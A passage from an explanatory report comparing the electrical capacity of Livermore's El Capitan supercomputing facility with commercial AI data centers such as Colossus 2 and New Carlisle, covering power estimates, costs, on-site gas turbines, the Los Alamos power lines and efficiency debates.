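Other new buildings will draw on the same supply. The environmental statement lists a 40,000-square-foot building for secure computing and a 10,000-square-foot institutional data center, both planned for 2024, and an 80,000-square-foot facility for network intelligence research planned for 2026. The list gives their floor area but not their power demand. It classes all three as offices, which suggests they would need far less power per square foot than Building 453. Congress also provided $67.3 million in fiscal 2023 for the Digital Infrastructure Capability Expansion project, according to DOE's *Laboratory Table* (2024).

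## How the laboratory's limit compares with commercial AI data centers

Livermore took five years to raise the power capacity of its main computing building to 85 MW. The largest commercial AI data centers can now supply their computers with about a gigawatt (1,000 MW) each. The comparison is valid only if both numbers leave out cooling, but companies often announce the power of a whole facility or of the grid connection they have requested.

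For Livermore, the 85 MW is already on the right basis. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Description of Facilities and Resources* lists 85 MW "for systems and peripherals", with additional power for the cooling system. (El Capitan and a 40 MW successor would therefore leave about 10 MW for smaller machines, not 4 MW.) The equivalent figure for a commercial site is its IT power, which the research group Epoch AI estimates for most of the largest ones. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these figures for early November:

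| Site | IT power | Multiple of Livermore's 85 MW | Multiple of El Capitan's benchmark power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, used by Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 12 | 35 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 11 | 32 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 10 | 28 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft), planned for 2028 | 2,263 MW | 27 | 76 |

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. It was the largest site in September, but New Carlisle passed it in October when two more buildings came into service. An undated overview by Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 as the largest again, at 1,246 MW, or 15 times Livermore's limit. That figure is probably newer, because the site is still growing.

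### How Epoch estimates a site's power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two main methods for estimating the power of a data center's computers. In the first, staff count the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimate how much heat this equipment can remove, and calculate the computers' power from that. In the second, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's share of its server's power, then add 14 percent for other computing equipment. The second method is more reliable, but companies seldom disclose how many chips they have.

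In the documents for its public share offering, SpaceX listed clusters for Colossus 2 that total at least 440,000 processors and about 830 MW of server power. Adding 14 percent gives 946 MW, which is roughly consistent with Epoch's counts of cooling equipment and gas turbines.

New Carlisle's power is harder to estimate because Amazon's buildings there have no outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch relies instead on regulatory filings and chip data, and assumes that a building enters service about five months after its roof is finished. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for New Carlisle means 740 to 1,450 MW, or 9 to 17 times Livermore's limit. The gap between the top two sites is therefore too small to tell which is larger.

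All these figures are capacities, whereas El Capitan's 29.68 MW is a measured load, so the last column of the table somewhat overstates the gap. Colossus 2's capacity is 27 times El Capitan's rated peak of 34.8 MW. AI data centers can also run well below capacity. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assumed that servers training AI models run at 80 percent of their maximum on average, and servers answering users' requests at only 20 percent.

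### What 40 MW of AI chips could do

According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site's second cluster has 110,000 Nvidia GB300 processors on 220 MW, or 2 kW per processor, including its share of the server. The extra 14 percent raises that to 2.28 kW. The 40 MW that the laboratory allowed for El Capitan could run about 17,500 of these processors, or 4 percent of the number at Colossus 2. The whole 85 MW could run about 37,000.

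As a check, 72 processors at 2 kW each would draw 144 kW. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts a rack of 72 previous-model processors at over 100 kW, compared with about 10 kW for an ordinary data center rack. El Capitan's cabinets draw even more, at 400 kW each.

Those 17,500 processors would be a poor replacement for El Capitan, because weapons simulation and AI training need different arithmetic. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, while an 8-bit number holds one or two. A simulation of an explosion calculates pressures and temperatures at many points over thousands of steps, and each step starts from the results of the one before, so small rounding errors can grow until they spoil the answer. Training an AI model consists of a huge number of small, noisy adjustments, so an error in any one matters much less. Epoch believes most training of frontier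 models now uses 8-bit numbers, which need far less circuitry and energy per calculation.

El Capitan can do both kinds of work. AMD rates each of its 43,808 chips at just under 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, about the same as Nvidia's H100, which Epoch uses as its unit of computing capacity. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, or about 26 times El Capitan's capacity. The ratio of their electrical power is close to that, so megawatts are a fair guide to computing capacity for AI work.

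The 17,500 GB300 processors would together reach about 0.02 exaflops in 64-bit work, less than 1 percent of El Capitan's theoretical peak of 2.79 exaflops. Nvidia gave each processor very little 64-bit hardware, enough for slightly more than 1 trillion operations per second. Programmers can build 64-bit results out of lower-precision calculations, but that takes extra work and does not suit every program.

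### Other limits on the comparison

An AI company that runs short of power can rent computing capacity elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's chips in Indiana and SpaceXAI's in Memphis. The laboratory can't do this for El Capitan, which runs on a classified network in a physically secure building. Because companies rent capacity from each other, a gigawatt site is not necessarily a single gigawatt computer. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, and any single training run may use only part of it.

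Livermore and commercial AI companies differ even more in their pace of buying than in the size of their facilities. Livermore installs one very large machine every several years, and the electrical capacity of Building 453 doubled about every six years from 2004 to 2022. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Better chips account for part of that growth, but power has also grown quickly. Colossus 2's IT power rose from 239 MW in October 2025, less than three times Livermore's limit, to 11 times the limit by June 2026.

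### How each side gets its power

Livermore depended on the federal government for approvals, money and electricity. SpaceXAI built a power plant.

The local grid could not deliver enough electricity in time, so the company installed portable gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the data center (Gaffney, 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). By July 2026 state regulators had counted 69 of them, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. Together they could generate about 1,775 MW, 14 times the capacity of the supply to Livermore's main site in 2019. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub* reported that a July satellite image also showed 720 large Tesla batteries. Batteries like these can absorb the sudden swings in demand that large computers cause.

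Mississippi had decided that portable turbines could run for up to a year without air permits. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over what it called an unpermitted power plant. The Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. People living nearby complain of constant noise, and one family told Gaffney that it keeps their children awake.

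The grid connection came later. On November 29, 2026, Musk wrote that a 500 kV link to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that serves Memphis, would add almost 1 GW. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reported that the utility had not confirmed any amount and that the last approval on record was for somewhat more than 100 MW. Two days after Musk's post, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the link was in use. Livermore's line runs at 115 kV. Delivering 1 GW at that voltage would take about 5,000 amperes, compared with 1,150 at 500 kV.

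Other developers have similar plans. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counted more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW announced since 2021, and found that the largest would run off the grid on their own power plants. About a third of planned data centers would generate power on site, mostly from gas, according to research by the data firm Cleanview cited in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

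### Time and money

The table compares Livermore's project with the two largest commercial sites. Its dates for New Carlisle come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

| | Livermore's ECFM | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity added | 40 MW | 946 MW | 1,037 MW |
| Work on the site begins | June 2020 | February 2025 | February 2024 |
| First large block of computers has power | not comparable | 239 MW after 8 months | 398 MW after 16 months |
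| All of the capacity above is ready | after 23 months | after 16 months | after 32 months |
| Cost including computers | about $720 million, with El Capitan | $35.8 billion | $39.3 billion |

The fairest comparison counts from the start of site work, because satellite images do not show how long the companies spent planning. On that basis, Livermore's construction was not especially slow for a project of its kind, but SpaceXAI added more than 20 times as much capacity in two thirds of the time. Livermore had also spent more than three years on approvals and design before site work began.

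AI companies have a reason to hurry that Livermore did not, because an idle site loses them money. Gaffney reports Cleanview's estimate that an AI data center brings in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 40 MW data center would bring in at least $400 million a year, about four times what ECFM cost. A company can therefore justify expensive temporary generators if they save it a few months.

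Epoch calculates the commercial costs in the table by applying the same rates to every site, so they are not independent estimates. The rates are $26 million per megawatt for servers and networks, and $12 million per megawatt for the facility, land and utility works. ECFM cost between $2.3 million and $2.6 million per megawatt, but it expanded an existing computing center.

Colossus 2's cost per megawatt may have been closer to Livermore's. SpaceX put its first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt in a draft of its prospectus, then deleted the number, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. That figure is about a quarter of the industry's usual cost, but it is very unlikely to include the chips and may also exclude the turbines. SpaceXAI also started with an existing building, which could explain some of the saving.

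Commercial AI data centers draw on far more money than the laboratory does. Congress gave ECFM $105.2 million. In its *S-1/A*, SpaceX expected to raise about $74.4 billion from its share sale, around 700 times as much, and planned to spend part of it on AI computing. Morningstar reported that Anthropic's contract for computing from SpaceX is worth $1.25 billion a month. That monthly amount is twice the Department of Energy's cost estimate for the whole of El Capitan.

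### Los Alamos and the Genesis Mission

The problem at Los Alamos is the power lines into the area. In May 2026 Mark Davis, the laboratory's deputy director for mission operations, told the county council that the two lines would be near capacity by 2028, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos lab faces increasing electric power demands amid AI growth* (2026). He attributed much of the growth in demand to computing. The laboratory is also expanding its production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons.

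NNSA wants to build a third line, 14 miles long, and has concluded that no alternative would be as reliable. The route crosses the Caja del Rio plateau, and the plan has caused disputes in the surrounding community. Livermore avoided such disputes because it could extend an existing line by about 3,000 feet.

The third line matters more because two new supercomputers are planned. NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build both, called Mission and Vision, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. It expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028, so the second would arrive just as the existing lines reach capacity. NNSA did not give either machine's power demand, so their share of the shortage cannot be reliably estimated. If the third line is late, Livermore's spare capacity could become more valuable to the weapons program, although NNSA has not proposed moving either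 machine there.

Both machines will run AI models as well as simulations, and NNSA presents them as part of the Genesis Mission. President Trump created that program in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge of combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI. Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that by July 2026 the government had committed more than $5 billion and chosen its first 278 projects. The program's consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies.

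These partnerships can shift power demand to the companies' data centers or to the laboratories. Microsoft pledged $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for computing and AI services on its own cloud. Researchers who use that credit will draw power at Microsoft's data centers rather than at a laboratory. But Los Alamos has put AI models on its own machine, Venado, and Davis mentioned partnerships with OpenAI and Nvidia. Classified work will probably also use models installed on the laboratories' own computers, which will add to the laboratories' demand.

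### Whether better efficiency reduces demand

Bronis de Supinski, the Livermore computing center's chief technology officer, doubts that more efficient chips would end these shortages. In an interview, *LLNL's computing chief on balancing AI innovation with sustainability* (Buntz, 2024), he argued that efficiency lets people run more and take on bigger problems, "which usually increases overall energy use".

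Livermore's own history supports him. Purple, the laboratory's big machine of the mid-2000s, had a planned speed of 100 trillion calculations per second and used 7.5 MW with cooling. El Capitan's peak speed is about 28,000 times higher, and it draws around 32 MW with cooling while running the benchmark. Power use roughly quadrupled even though calculations per watt rose more than 6,000-fold.

National forecasts also support his view. Smith and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimated that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. They expect 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. They wrote that hardware will keep getting more efficient, but that "the scale and growth of computational demand more than offset these efficiency gains" (quoted in Marshall, 2026, *US data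 centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

The Berkeley forecast is weak support for de Supinski's causal claim. It takes growth in demand as an input, based on the number of chips that analysts expect manufacturers to ship, so it cannot show that better efficiency caused that growth. AI companies might have wanted nearly as much computing even if chips had stopped improving, in which case efficiency is holding electricity use down. There is also a counterexample from 2010 to 2014, when demand grew slowly enough for efficiency to keep up. Berkeley Lab found in 2016 that US data centers' electricity use had grown by only about 4 percent over that period, even though they were doing much more work.

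The laboratory's limit is very unlikely to keep up with commercial AI data centers before 2030. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from the electric industry research institute EPRI, projects that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by then. Smith and colleagues put the low end of that range at about 390 TWh, and cite a 2025 International Energy Agency forecast of around 430 TWh. Even the lower figure is twice what data centers used in 2024. These forecasts could prove too high if chips or grid connections fall short, which the Berkeley model does not account for.

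De Supinski thought the source of the electricity mattered more than efficiency. Commercial sites do poorly on that measure. A study of 403 very large US data centers attributed 54 percent of their electricity to fossil fuels, according to UCLA's *These U.S. data centers use four times the power used in LA*. EPRI expects natural gas to provide most of the new supply under current policies.
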